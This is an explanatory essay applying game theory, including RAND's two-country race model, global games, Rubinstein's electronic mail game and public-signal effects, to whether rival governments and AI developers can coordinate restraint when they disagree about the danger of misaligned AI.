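# Coordination when rivals disagree about whether an AI threat is real

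## What must rivals decide together, and why does it matter whether they agree on the danger?

Governments and companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may share an interest in holding back. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could harm both the country that built it and that country's rivals. Joint restraint, in which all the main rivals coordinate to slow, stop or contain dangerous AI development, may make each of them safer. A rival that holds back alone may lose money, influence or military strength without becoming any safer.

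Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this predicament. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does, so neither cooperates and both end up worse off than if they had. In a coordination game, an action becomes more attractive as more actors take it, so "all act" and "nobody acts" can both be equilibria, meaning that no actor gains by changing its strategy alone.

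Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their incentives, such as a penalty for racing ahead, while those in a coordination game need confidence in one another. Which game they are playing depends partly on how bad they think a misaligned AI would be, and they may not agree on that.

### RAND's two-country model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research institute RAND, present a small model of the choice facing two identical countries, with the United States and China in mind. The countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks, and exactly one will succeed. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and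 an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

The payoffs depend on four quantities. The first country to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B from adopting the technology later. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer damage c, which covers misuse, loss of control over a misaligned system and war between great powers. Staying at the baseline pace is only a mild form of joint restraint, since both countries are still working towards AGI, and the payoffs include no damage from AGI built at that pace.

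The table gives one country's expected payoff, in general and for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. These values make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If c = 3 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Restrain | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 5 | 7 |
| Restrain | Accelerate | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 1 | 3 |
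| Accelerate | Accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 3 | 5 |

A country that accelerates against a restrained rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The expected gain from speed is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.25 × 8 = 2 in the example. The country must weigh that gain against c, the damage that joint restraint would have avoided.

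When the gain from speed exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 1, a country gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating against a restrained rival, and 5 instead of 3 by accelerating against an accelerating one, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. When the gain from speed is below c, they are in a coordination game, where each country does best by matching its rival. At c = 3, a country gets 6 instead of 5 by showing restraint against a restrained rival, and 3 instead of 1 by accelerating against an accelerating one. Both countries prefer joint restraint to a mutual race, but both outcomes are equilibria.

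Much of the argument about AI races is over whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the premise, held by those who favour racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the racers' own assumptions. Suppose that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A race for it then gives the laggard a reason to attack before the project is complete, raises the risk of losing control of the system, and puts extreme power in the hands of whoever runs the winning project. The paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*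 (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### One convinced country and one sceptical country

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. They leave two departures from this assumption to future work. First, countries may hold different information. A private signal is evidence about the danger that only one actor sees, and it is correct on average but has some error. An accident inside one country's laboratory might provide such a signal. Second, countries may see the same evidence and judge it differently because they have different priors. An actor's prior is what it believes before the evidence arrives, so actors with different priors can see the same evidence and still disagree. Like the RAND paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,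 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists differing beliefs, in its case about the cost, as an extension of its model.

RAND's payoffs also imply what happens when rivals simply disagree, whatever the reason, although RAND does not report this result itself. Suppose one country puts c at 3, its rival puts c at 1, and each knows the other's view. The sceptical country accelerates whatever it expects the convinced country to do. The convinced country can foresee this, so it compares a payoff of 1 for restraint with 3 for acceleration, and accelerates too. It gets 3 instead of the 6 it would have got from joint restraint, and its grasp of the danger makes no difference to what it does.

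The sceptical country also does worse in a mutual race, which it values at 5, than under joint restraint, which it values at 6. It would therefore sign a deal that bound both sides, but it would break one that relied on good faith, because breaking the deal is worth 1 more to it than keeping it. A penalty larger than 1 would remove that incentive. So the two governments could agree on how to act while still disagreeing about the danger, as long as the sceptic sees some danger and somebody can detect and punish a breach.

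If rivals choose repeatedly, each can punish the other for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p, and both countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each country restrains itself until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint when p is high and joint restraint brings better interim returns than a mutual race.

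Their condition has an implication for disagreement that they do not draw out. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the threat of a permanent race deters any country whose c exceeds (1 − p) times the gain from speed. With p at 0.9, the sceptical country gains 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from one round of cheating and loses 1 from the permanent race that follows. This country would always accelerate in a single decision, but here it would restrain itself, provided that it expects its rival to do the same and that each side would notice a breach before AGI arrives. Those are demanding requirements. If acceleration also brings higher interim returns, as it might well for companies with products to sell, the threat must outweigh those returns too.

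### How much confidence restraint requires

In the single decision, the convinced country may not know what its rival will do. If it assigns probability q to the rival restraining and c is 3, its expected payoff is 6q + 1(1 − q) from restraint and 5q + 3(1 − q) from acceleration. Restraint does at least as well when q is two thirds or more.

The general rule follows in the same way. If the rival restrains, the convinced country gains c minus the gain from speed by restraining as well. If the rival accelerates, restraint costs the convinced country the whole gain from speed. Weighing the two cases by q and 1 − q gives

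q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

This inequality, too, follows from RAND's table but does not appear in RAND's report. At c = 4 the convinced country needs a 50% chance that its rival will show restraint, and at c = 20 it needs only a 10% chance. Below c = 2 the right-hand side exceeds one, so no amount of confidence is enough and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman make the same point in words. A state has reason to defect once the probability that its rival is cooperating drops below a critical level, and that level falls as the stakes grow. With their illustrative payoffs, the level is one ninth. This assumes that a lone defector receives 2 and a lone cooperator 0, as their argument requires, but their table reverses those two numbers if read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still support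 an agreement, which seems right for two states that both fear a race.

They go further, though, and suggest that it would be enough for both parties to show that they are reliably rational. That holds only because they assume states are well informed about what superintelligence would mean. A rational country that puts c at 1 accelerates, so proof of its rationality would make a rival convinced of the danger more certain of a race.

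### What lone restraint can prevent

These results depend mostly on RAND's assumption that a single accelerating country brings on the whole of c, even when the cautious country reaches AGI first. A country that holds back alone therefore prevents none of the harm. Once the rival accelerates, the convinced country gets 4 − c by holding back and 6 − c by racing, so c cancels out of the comparison and racing is better by 2 however large c is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race to deploy AGI.

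Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made catastrophe likelier than one does. Some arithmetic on their table suggests how much. If damage follows only when an accelerating country wins, which is close to how Roussel and colleagues treat it, a lone accelerator causes the damage with probability 0.75, and a country that holds back against it averts a quarter of the expected harm. At c = 3 the convinced country must be five-sixths confident that its rival will hold back, more than before, because accelerating against a restrained rival is less dangerous. Above c = 8 it holds back whatever the rival does, because a quarter of the damage outweighs the 2 that it gives up.

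Or suppose that one accelerating country causes exactly half the damage that two cause. Then each country restrains if half of c exceeds 2 and accelerates otherwise, whatever its rival does, so there is no coordination problem.

The technology determines how much one country's caution protects anyone while another races, which directly affects how much trust matters. If the danger comes from whichever project is least careful, RAND's assumption is about right. If the danger grows with the number of careless projects, a country that is frightened enough has reason to stop on its own.

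### Doubting the danger and doubting the rival

A country that refuses to restrain may doubt the danger, or it may doubt its rival. From outside the two look alike.

Doubt about the danger affects c, which RAND treats as a single number but which can be read as the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 has a c of 3, so it counts as convinced even though it thinks catastrophe unlikely. Its sceptical rival might put the chance of the same loss at 10 per cent, for a c of 1. Two governments that both take the threat seriously can therefore fall on opposite sides of the line, here 20 per cent, and that is enough to wreck joint restraint in the example. Better evidence about AI systems is the natural remedy for this doubt, at least where the two sides would read it the same way.

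Doubt about the rival affects the decision through q. Katzke and Futerman give a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it refrains. It rates Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it builds. The American government makes this choice because of its estimate of what China will do, even though it accepts that the project might end humanity.

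Doubt about a rival can also lead both countries to accelerate even when both believe the warnings. Suppose two countries both put c at 3, so that each would restrain if it trusted the other. Each sees only a 60 per cent chance that its rival is convinced too, and expects an unconvinced rival to accelerate. Its confidence in the rival's restraint can then be at most 60 per cent, short of the two thirds it needs. At 60 per cent, it values restraint at 4 and acceleration at 4.2, so both countries accelerate. An observer could easily and wrongly take the result as proof that neither believed the warnings.

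Greater mutual confidence does not necessarily fix this. Suppose each country is 90 per cent sure that the other is convinced of the danger, but believes the other is only 60 per cent sure that it is convinced too. Each then expects its rival to abandon restraint, so both accelerate. Beliefs about what another actor believes, or about what that actor thinks others believe, are called higher-order beliefs. They can make a coordination game fail even when everyone's view of the facts would support joint action.

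Common knowledge of the danger would rule out this kind of failure. The danger is common knowledge when everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows of it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but thinks that nobody else knows. Once one student says so aloud, each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that too. The remark is a public signal, meaning evidence that all actors see and that all know the others see. Abraham and colleagues hold that cooperation between the United States and China on AGI will need ways to establish common knowledge and to verify what each side is doing. Even with common knowledge, the mutual race would remain an equilibrium, so each side would still have to expect the other to choose restraint.

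Evidence about misaligned AI is seldom this public. Much of it starts out inside one laboratory or government, and the others have to guess what it contains. Economists study such situations with global games, which are coordination games in which each actor sees its own noisy signal of the fact that determines the payoffs. An actor typically joins only if its evidence is stronger than some cutoff. Under certain conditions only one cutoff is an equilibrium, though this has been proved for coordination games in general and not for AI in particular.

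## How can a little private doubt stop everyone from acting?

Very small private errors about payoffs can decide whether rivals act together. Carlsson and van Damme proved this for games in which two players each have two choices, in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). When both players know the payoffs exactly, the theory allows either joint action or joint inaction. But if each player sees the payoffs with a slight error of its own, only one outcome remains, and it can be the one both players like less.

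*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey for economists, presents the simplest example, in which two players decide whether to invest. The same numbers can describe restraint in AI development if the rivalry has the features that the example assumes, though some of those features are doubtful.

### The linear example

Let θ be the seriousness of the danger and l the share of the other actors who show restraint. An actor gets θ − 1 + l if it shows restraint and 0 if it carries on. Restraint therefore gives it θ − 1 if no others show restraint and θ if they all do.

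Suppose first that θ is common knowledge. If θ is above 1, an actor does better by showing restraint even if no one else does. If θ is below 0, it does better by carrying on even if everyone else shows restraint. Between 0 and 1, each actor does best by doing what the others do, so joint restraint and a general race are both equilibria.

One rival's restraint could make the others safer whatever they do, so a payoff of 0 for carrying on may be wrong for AI. Morris and Shin consider this kind of benefit by adding an amount δ to an actor's payoff whenever the other one acts. This changes nobody's best choice, because an actor receives δ whether or not it acts too. But the actors lose more by failing to coordinate. With δ at 1 and θ at 0.4, joint restraint gives each actor 1.4 instead of 0.4. Adding δ also turns the cases just below θ = 0 into prisoner's dilemmas.

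Each actor now receives a signal equal to θ plus its own error, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, every value of θ is equally likely, so an actor's best estimate of θ is its signal. All actors know how the signals are generated. Each expects its rival's signal to be centered on its own, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ because both signals contain error.

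### Eliminating strategies round by round

Morris and Shin solve the game by the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. They discard every choice that a rational actor would never make, then every choice that stops making sense once the others have discarded theirs, and so on. As an example, we can use two governments and a σ of 0.1.

A government with a signal above 1 restrains whatever it expects its rival to do. At worst, then, a government with a signal of 0.9 expects its rival to restrain only if the rival's own signal is above 1. The chance of that is 24 per cent, so restraint is worth 0.9 − 1 + 0.24 = 0.14, which is better than the 0 it gets from not restraining. The same calculation gives zero at a signal of about 0.85, so every government with a signal above that restrains.

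That conclusion changes the value of restraint for a government with a signal of 0.8. When it could count on restraint only from a rival with a signal above 1, the chance that its rival would also hold back was 8 per cent, and restraint was worth −0.12. Now it can count on restraint from any rival with a signal above 0.85, so the chance is 36 per cent and restraint is worth 0.16.

Reluctance spreads in the same way from the weakest signals upwards. A government with a signal below 0 carries on. A government with a signal of 0.1 can at best expect its rival to restrain whenever the rival's signal is above 0. Even then, the chance that the rival restrains is only 76 per cent, so restraint is worth 0.1 − 1 + 0.76 = −0.14 and this government carries on too. Expecting this, governments with slightly stronger signals become less willing to restrain.

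| Round | Carries on if the signal is below | Restrains if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The two bounds close in on 0.5, and the only strategy left is to restrain above 0.5 and carry on below it.

The size of the error affects how quickly the bounds converge, but not where they meet. With σ at 0.1, thirteen rounds bring the upper bound within 0.01 of one half. With σ at 0.01, the first round lowers it only to 0.97, and getting equally close takes more than a hundred rounds. No cabinet reasons through a hundred rounds of what its rival must think. Morris and Shin reply that it doesn't need to, because a crude rule leads to the same choice. Under this rule, a cabinet takes its signal as the estimate of θ, assumes that every level of participation by others is equally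 likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Experiments can test how close people come to this in practice.

### Why every level of participation is equally likely

The assumption in that rule is the correct belief for an actor exactly at the cutoff, though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Suppose many actors each restrain if their signal is above some cutoff, and one actor's signal falls exactly on it. The others who restrain are those with higher signals. Since they all observe the same θ, a higher signal means a larger error. The share of others who restrain is therefore the share whose errors were larger than this actor's.

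An actor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell how its error ranks among everyone's. Its signal is the sum of θ and its error, and because every θ was equally likely beforehand, the signal contains no information about how much of that sum is error. The actor might have the largest error, in which case nobody else restrains, or the smallest, in which case everybody does, and every rank in between is just as likely. Its average guess for l, the share of actors who restrain, is therefore one half. It is indifferent when θ − 1 + ½ = 0, which puts the cutoff at ½.

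The belief is accurate only at the cutoff. An actor with a signal of 0.9, for example, should expect most of the others to restrain. The rule still gives the right choice because the errors in the belief never change which option is better.

With only two actors, the belief amounts to a fifty-fifty guess about whether the rival will act. If the actors are identical and face two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against that guess. Carlsson and van Damme showed that as players' errors shrink toward zero, they end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-choice games generally, including games where the players have different stakes.

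In *Global Games*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yildiz defines risk dominance for unequal players by adding the confidence each side needs that the other will cooperate. If one country would restrain itself given a 20 per cent chance that its rival will too, and the rival would need a 70 per cent chance, the sum is below 100 per cent and joint restraint is risk dominant. The country with more to lose can make up for its partner's reluctance, at least when both know how the stakes differ.

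### What the rivals forgo

For any θ between 0 and ½, joint restraint would leave every actor better off than a race, and it would be an equilibrium if θ were common knowledge. When actors have only private signals with very small errors, nobody restrains itself. With larger errors, a few do because they happen to overestimate the danger. At θ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, about 16 per cent of a large population restrains itself, and each of these actors receives a payoff of −0.44.

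Coordination can fail even when everyone is nearly certain of the facts. Suppose two governments both receive a signal of 0.4 and σ is 0.02. Each is at least 99 per cent sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99 per cent sure that the other is that sure, and at least 99 per cent sure at the next level up. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, they could both hold back. Without that common knowledge, the only rational choice for each is to carry on. Morris and Shin, who use this case with general values, show why such assurances do not amount to common knowledge. However small σ is, a government always sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival received a weaker signal than its own, so at some level of "they believe that we believe", its confidence no longer exceeds 50 per cent.

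Applying the global-game argument to RAND's two-country example suggests how much private doubt could matter. In that example, joint restraint is an equilibrium once the damage c exceeds 2, but it is risk dominant only above 4, where a country needs less than 50 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint. If each country saw c with a small private error, reluctance to show restraint would spread from countries that see c below 2 to those that see higher values, up to 4. At c = 3, two countries that both prefer joint restraint would race. Abraham and colleagues do not make this argument themselves, and it relies on the same assumptions about signals.

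### When action works only if enough actors join

In the linear example, each additional participant helps a little, but some joint actions succeed or fail as a whole. For instance, a moratorium on a dangerous kind of training might be worthless unless nearly every capable company observed it.

*Global Games I* (Oyama, 2023) treats this case as a regime change game, a term from models of revolts and currency attacks. A player who joins gains 1 if the action succeeds, but gives up k either way. The action succeeds if l, the share of others who join, exceeds 1 − θ. Here θ has a new meaning. It measures how easily the action succeeds, so how serious the danger is would have to enter through the size of the gain.

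An actor at the cutoff again treats all values of l as equally likely, so it puts the chance of success at θ. Its expected gain from joining is θ − k, which is zero at the cutoff, so the cutoff is θ = k. If joining costs 0.3, actors join when the action needs less than 70 per cent of them. They don't join an action that needs 80 per cent, although each would be 0.7 better off if all of them joined. If success is worth G instead of 1, the cutoff becomes k/G. A graver threat raises G, so actors will join actions that need a larger share of them.

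This formula applies to a large population, not to two rivals. With one other actor, l can only be 0 or 1, so for any θ between 0 and 1 the action succeeds exactly when the rival joins. If an actor thinks the rival is equally likely to join or not, joining is worth ½ − k at every such θ. When errors are small and k is below one half, both join whenever joint action can succeed, but if k is above one half, neither joins unless one could succeed alone. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1, evidence about how easily the action succeeds therefore doesn't affect whether they join.

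With several rivals, coordination is much harder if every one of them must join. Among n identical actors, one at the cutoff considers it equally likely that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 others will join. If the action needs everyone, that actor sees a 1/n chance of success, so joining is worthwhile only if the cost is below 1/n of the gain. Two companies would each accept a cost of up to half the gain, but five would each accept only up to a fifth. An agreement that could still work without one or two of the companies would be far easier to start. These figures follow from the same reasoning as the cutoff above, although Oyama gives only the large-population case.

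### The electronic mail game

Rivals can tell each other what they know, confirm that they have understood, and still fail to coordinate. The economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game in 1989 to show that this can happen however many confirmations they exchange.

Suppose two governments face a danger that is probably not real. If it is not real, carrying on as before is best. If it is real, each government gains 2 if both show restraint, a government that shows restraint alone loses 3, and a government that carries on gets 0. Only government A learns whether the danger is real. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a warning to B, B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each government sees only how many messages its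 own computer has sent.

If B receives nothing, it concludes that there is almost certainly no danger and carries on. If A sends a warning and hears nothing back, either the warning or B's reply was lost. A lost warning is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because B replies only if the warning arrives. A therefore thinks B is probably carrying on. Even if B would show restraint after receiving the warning, the expected value of restraint for A would be 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.5, so A carries on even though it knows the danger is real.

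B can work this out. If B has received the warning, replied and heard nothing more, either its reply was lost, which leaves A in the position just described, or A's next message was lost. The odds are the same as before, so B carries on. The same argument applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and to every later stage. The exchange runs to about a hundred messages on average, and the last ones change nothing. Each confirmation adds another layer of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires every layer.

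The outcome depends on a side losing more by restraining alone than it would gain from joint restraint. If the gain were 3 and the loss 2, A would restrain when it sent its warning, as long as it expected B to restrain when it received it. This is risk dominance again, and Morris and Shin report that later work by Morris, Rob and Shin traced the effect of small private doubts to equilibria that are not risk-dominant.

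The confirmations cause some of the harm, because a missing reply makes A doubt that its message arrived. If the computers sent a single warning and no replies, A would be 99 per cent sure that B had received it. Restraint would then be worth 1.95 to A if B acted on the warning, and joint restraint would be an equilibrium.

Later papers changed how the players communicate. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet openly but never all at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both sides in the same way. The two sides can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. A government that hears from the mediator has good reason to think that its rival has heard too, without waiting for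 a reply. A well-placed third party may therefore help more than a longer bilateral exchange, and a warning that everyone sees together could help even more.

### Would any danger make a rival stop alone?

For the elimination argument to start, there must be signals at one extreme that make carrying on best whatever others do, and signals at the other that make restraint best whatever others do. These signals can be very unlikely. Morris and Shin stress that the mere possibility that the other player has received such a signal influences behaviour, however small the errors are.

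The lower extreme is plausible for AI, since some actors may see evidence that the danger is slight and the commercial or military advantage large. The upper extreme is less plausible, because in RAND's model a country that stops alone never protects itself, however large c is. Restraint therefore has no starting point at the high end from which to spread down, and a general race remains an equilibrium at every level of danger. Reluctance to stop still spreads up from the low end as far as c = 4. Small private doubts can therefore rule out joint restraint when c is between 2 and 4, and nothing in the argument ensures joint restraint above 4.

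If damage instead follows only when an accelerating country wins the race, then once c exceeds 8, a country restrains itself whatever its rival does. This restores the missing extreme, so the argument can start from both ends, and the payoffs give a single cutoff, again at c = 4. Whether alarm can spread between rivals therefore depends on whether one rival's caution averts any of the harm while the other races.

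Revolts raise a similar problem, since a lone rebel rarely topples a government. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models how a violent vanguard might mobilise the public, and finds multiple equilibria, including one where a revolution may happen and another where it certainly does not. If AI rivalry resembles that model more than the linear example, better private evidence alone may never be enough to start joint restraint.

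### Two or three large actors

Bank runs and currency attacks involve thousands of people, while advanced AI involves a few governments and companies. A small number of players does not by itself prevent the argument from applying. Carlsson and van Damme began with two players, and in the linear example the cutoff is ½ for any number of players.

The outcome is harder to predict when the actors are unequal. In 2000, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that each player's incentive to act rises with the actions of others. They found that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on the fine detail of the errors. This cannot happen with two players and two choices, but Morris and Shin cite a three-player example by Carlsson in which it does. Morris and Shin also describe a currency-attack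 model with one large trader among many small ones, where the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed.

Unequal information matters less when the stakes are equal. In Morris and Shin's three-player example, two players have far more accurate signals than the third, but the cutoff is the same as if all three signals were equally accurate. The prediction is therefore fairly robust for two large powers. If a third power or a dominant company has different stakes, an analyst would need to know how good each actor's evidence is, and much of that evidence is secret.

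### Do rivals know how each other's evidence arises?

The linear example drops common knowledge of the danger but still assumes common knowledge of how signals arise, how large the errors tend to be and what everyone believed beforehand (the common prior). Morris and Shin admit that this is hard to defend literally, since the purpose was to get away from common knowledge. They treat the signals as a convenient way to generate uncertainty about what others will do. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, likewise call the common prior and the signals a roundabout way of introducing that uncertainty.

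*Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a weaker assumption is enough. It uses rank beliefs, meaning how likely an actor thinks it is that its own evidence points to a higher payoff from acting than its opponents' evidence does. If the actors are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, and nearly certain that the others are too, only one action remains rational. Balbus and colleagues extend this result to very large populations. Rivals therefore do not need to know how each other's laboratories collect evidence, but they do need a shared view of how an undecided actor ranks its own evidence against the others'.

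That is still a strong assumption for AI rivals. A company that has just had a serious accident in its own laboratory may well assume that others are less alarmed. Suppose that actors at the cutoff typically think there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival has seen weaker evidence. In the linear example, the cutoff equals that probability, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Believing that others are complacent makes restraint rarer even if the belief is false. Rivals who start from different priors may not agree about these comparisons at all.

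The cutoff also depends on what actors believed beforehand. It is ½ when private signals become very accurate while the prior stays comparatively vague. Yildiz shows that if the prior sharpens along with the signals in a suitable proportion, the cutoff can take any value between 0 and 1. If actors are also unsure how widely θ might vary, both choices can remain possible over a middle range, unless a large surprise has moved them well away from their earlier expectations. In *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*, Angeletos and Pavan (2012) add that several equilibria often return when the game itself generates the actors' information. This could easily apply to AI, where a rival's decision to pause is evidence of what it has seen.

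Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) raise the most far-reaching objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability*. They show that for any action that survives elimination, some small change in an actor's beliefs makes it the only one that survives. They assume that the possible payoffs and beliefs are sufficiently varied, which means, among other things, that every action is dominant under some possible payoffs. Under this assumption, the small errors in a global game are one of many ways to disturb common knowledge. They lead to a race at θ = 0.3, but a different disturbance, just as small, would lead to joint restraint.

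Reluctance can still spread from one actor to the next, and when nothing else is known, it is reasonable to start by assuming that an actor is equally likely to be more or less alarmed than its rival. But an analyst who cannot observe the rivals' beliefs in fine detail has no firm basis for the number ½. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions that survive small mistakes about beliefs are those that hold for every strategy left after elimination in the original game. In the linear example, these predictions are that actors carry on when θ is below 0 and restrain themselves when it is above 1.

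## What does a public warning change?

If private doubt can stop rivals from restraining themselves, an obvious remedy is to tell them all the same thing at the same time. For example, an international scientific panel might publish an estimate of the danger. Each government would learn something about both the danger and what its rivals now believe, and what it learns about its rivals can matter more.

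### A public estimate in the linear example

Morris and Shin add a public signal to the linear example, in which restraint is worth θ − 1 + l and carrying on is worth 0. They were writing about investment, so applying their results to AI is an analogy. All actors see a public estimate y, and the true danger θ follows a normal distribution around y with standard deviation τ. Each actor also has its own private signal x, whose error has standard deviation σ. Its best estimate of the danger is a weighted average,

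(σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²),

which leans towards the public figure when private signals are noisy.

An actor restrains itself if its best estimate exceeds a cutoff κ. At the cutoff it is indifferent, so κ − 1 + l = 0, and κ equals the share of others that it expects to carry on. Without a public signal, that share was one half. The public estimate y changes this because it helps the actor judge how its own signal ranks. If the actor's best estimate is above y, its private signal must be higher still, since averaging with y pulled the estimate down. It should then expect a rival to have a lower private signal and to carry on.

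Morris and Shin turn this reasoning into an equation for the cutoff:

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The right-hand side is the probability that an actor at the cutoff assigns to a rival carrying on. It is one half when κ equals y and grows as κ moves above y. γ measures how strong public evidence is relative to private evidence, and it rises when private signals get noisier or the public signal gets more precise. If γ is close to zero, the right-hand side stays near one half whatever y is, and the cutoff returns to ½.

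Suppose σ² and τ² are both 2/15, so that public and private errors each have a standard deviation of about 0.37 and γ is 5. The cutoff is then about 0.90 when y is 1/3 and about 0.10 when y is 2/3. (To check the first cutoff, 2.236 × (0.896 − 0.333) is about 1.26, and a standard normal variable falls below 1.26 about 89.6 per cent of the time.)

Most of this shift occurs because the estimate is public. Suppose instead that two governments each receive the same estimate in a secret briefing, and each believes its rival has heard nothing and suspects nothing. Each therefore expects its rival to use the old cutoff of ½. If a government's own best estimate is exactly ½, it sees an even chance that its rival's signal is above ½, so its own cutoff also stays at ½ and the briefing changes only its view of the danger. The table compares public and secret delivery when the true danger is 0.6.

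| Message | Cutoff for the best estimate | Private signal needed for restraint | Chance that a government restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1/3, in secret | 0.50 | 0.67 | 43% |
| y = 1/3, in public | 0.90 | 1.46 | 1% |
| y = 2/3, in secret | 0.50 | 0.33 | 77% |
| y = 2/3, in public | 0.10 | −0.46 | 99.8% |

### The publicity multiplier

Morris and Shin measure the extra force of publicity by asking how far an actor's private signal would have to fall to cancel a small rise in y. If the actor cared only about the danger, the answer would be σ²/τ² for each unit of y, which keeps its best estimate unchanged. In equilibrium the private signal must fall further, because a higher y also makes restraint by others more likely. Differentiating the cutoff equation gives

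(σ²/τ² + √γ φ) / (1 − √γ φ),

where φ is the height of the normal curve at √γ(κ − y). Dividing this by σ²/τ² gives the publicity multiplier:

(1 + (τ²/σ²)√γ φ) / (1 − √γ φ).

The subtraction in the denominator reflects how expectations reinforce each other. A government becomes more willing to hold back when it expects its rival to be more willing, and the rival can work this out.

The multiplier is largest at y = ½, where κ is also ½ and φ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and it shrinks as y moves away from ½. If σ² and τ² are both 0.5, then γ is 1.33 and the largest multiplier is 1.461/0.539, or about 2.7. If σ² and τ² are both 2/15, as in the table, it is 1.892/0.108, or about 17.5. Public and private evidence are equally accurate in both cases, so they would get equal weight if only accuracy mattered. With the table's values, raising y from 1/3 to 2/3 lowers the private signal needed for restraint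 by 1.92, almost six times the 0.33 that information alone would justify.

Morris and Shin write that the multiplier becomes very small when private evidence is very accurate, but their formula gives the opposite. With τ² at 0.5 and σ at 0.1, the multiplier at y = ½ is about 4.1. The total effect of the public signal does become small. At these values, a rise of 0.1 in y offsets a fall of only 0.008 in the private signal, compared with 0.002 on information alone.

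The evidence they offer for the effect is mostly anecdotal. Financial markets react strongly to central bank statements that repeat what everyone knew, and a conference call with hundreds of investors moves prices more than separate conversations with the same content. They also cite a 1998 statistical test by the economist Michael Chwe. Advertisers pay more per viewer for slots during the Super Bowl than for slots with smaller audiences. Chwe reasoned that a huge shared audience should be worth most to sellers of goods that people buy partly because others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, and worth little extra to sellers of batteries. He found that the sellers of social goods were the ones who paid the premium. This is evidence that advertisers value common knowledge, though it doesn't measure how much customers respond to it.

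### Reassurance is as powerful as warning

In the cutoff equation, a reassuring public estimate of 1/3 raises the cutoff by exactly as much as an alarming estimate of 2/3 lowers it. After the reassuring estimate, a government whose own evidence puts the danger at 1.2 will carry on, even though that evidence alone would justify restraint whatever anyone else did. Combining the evidence with the public figure gives a best estimate of 0.77, which is still high, but the government carries on because it expects its rival to have seen much less alarming evidence.

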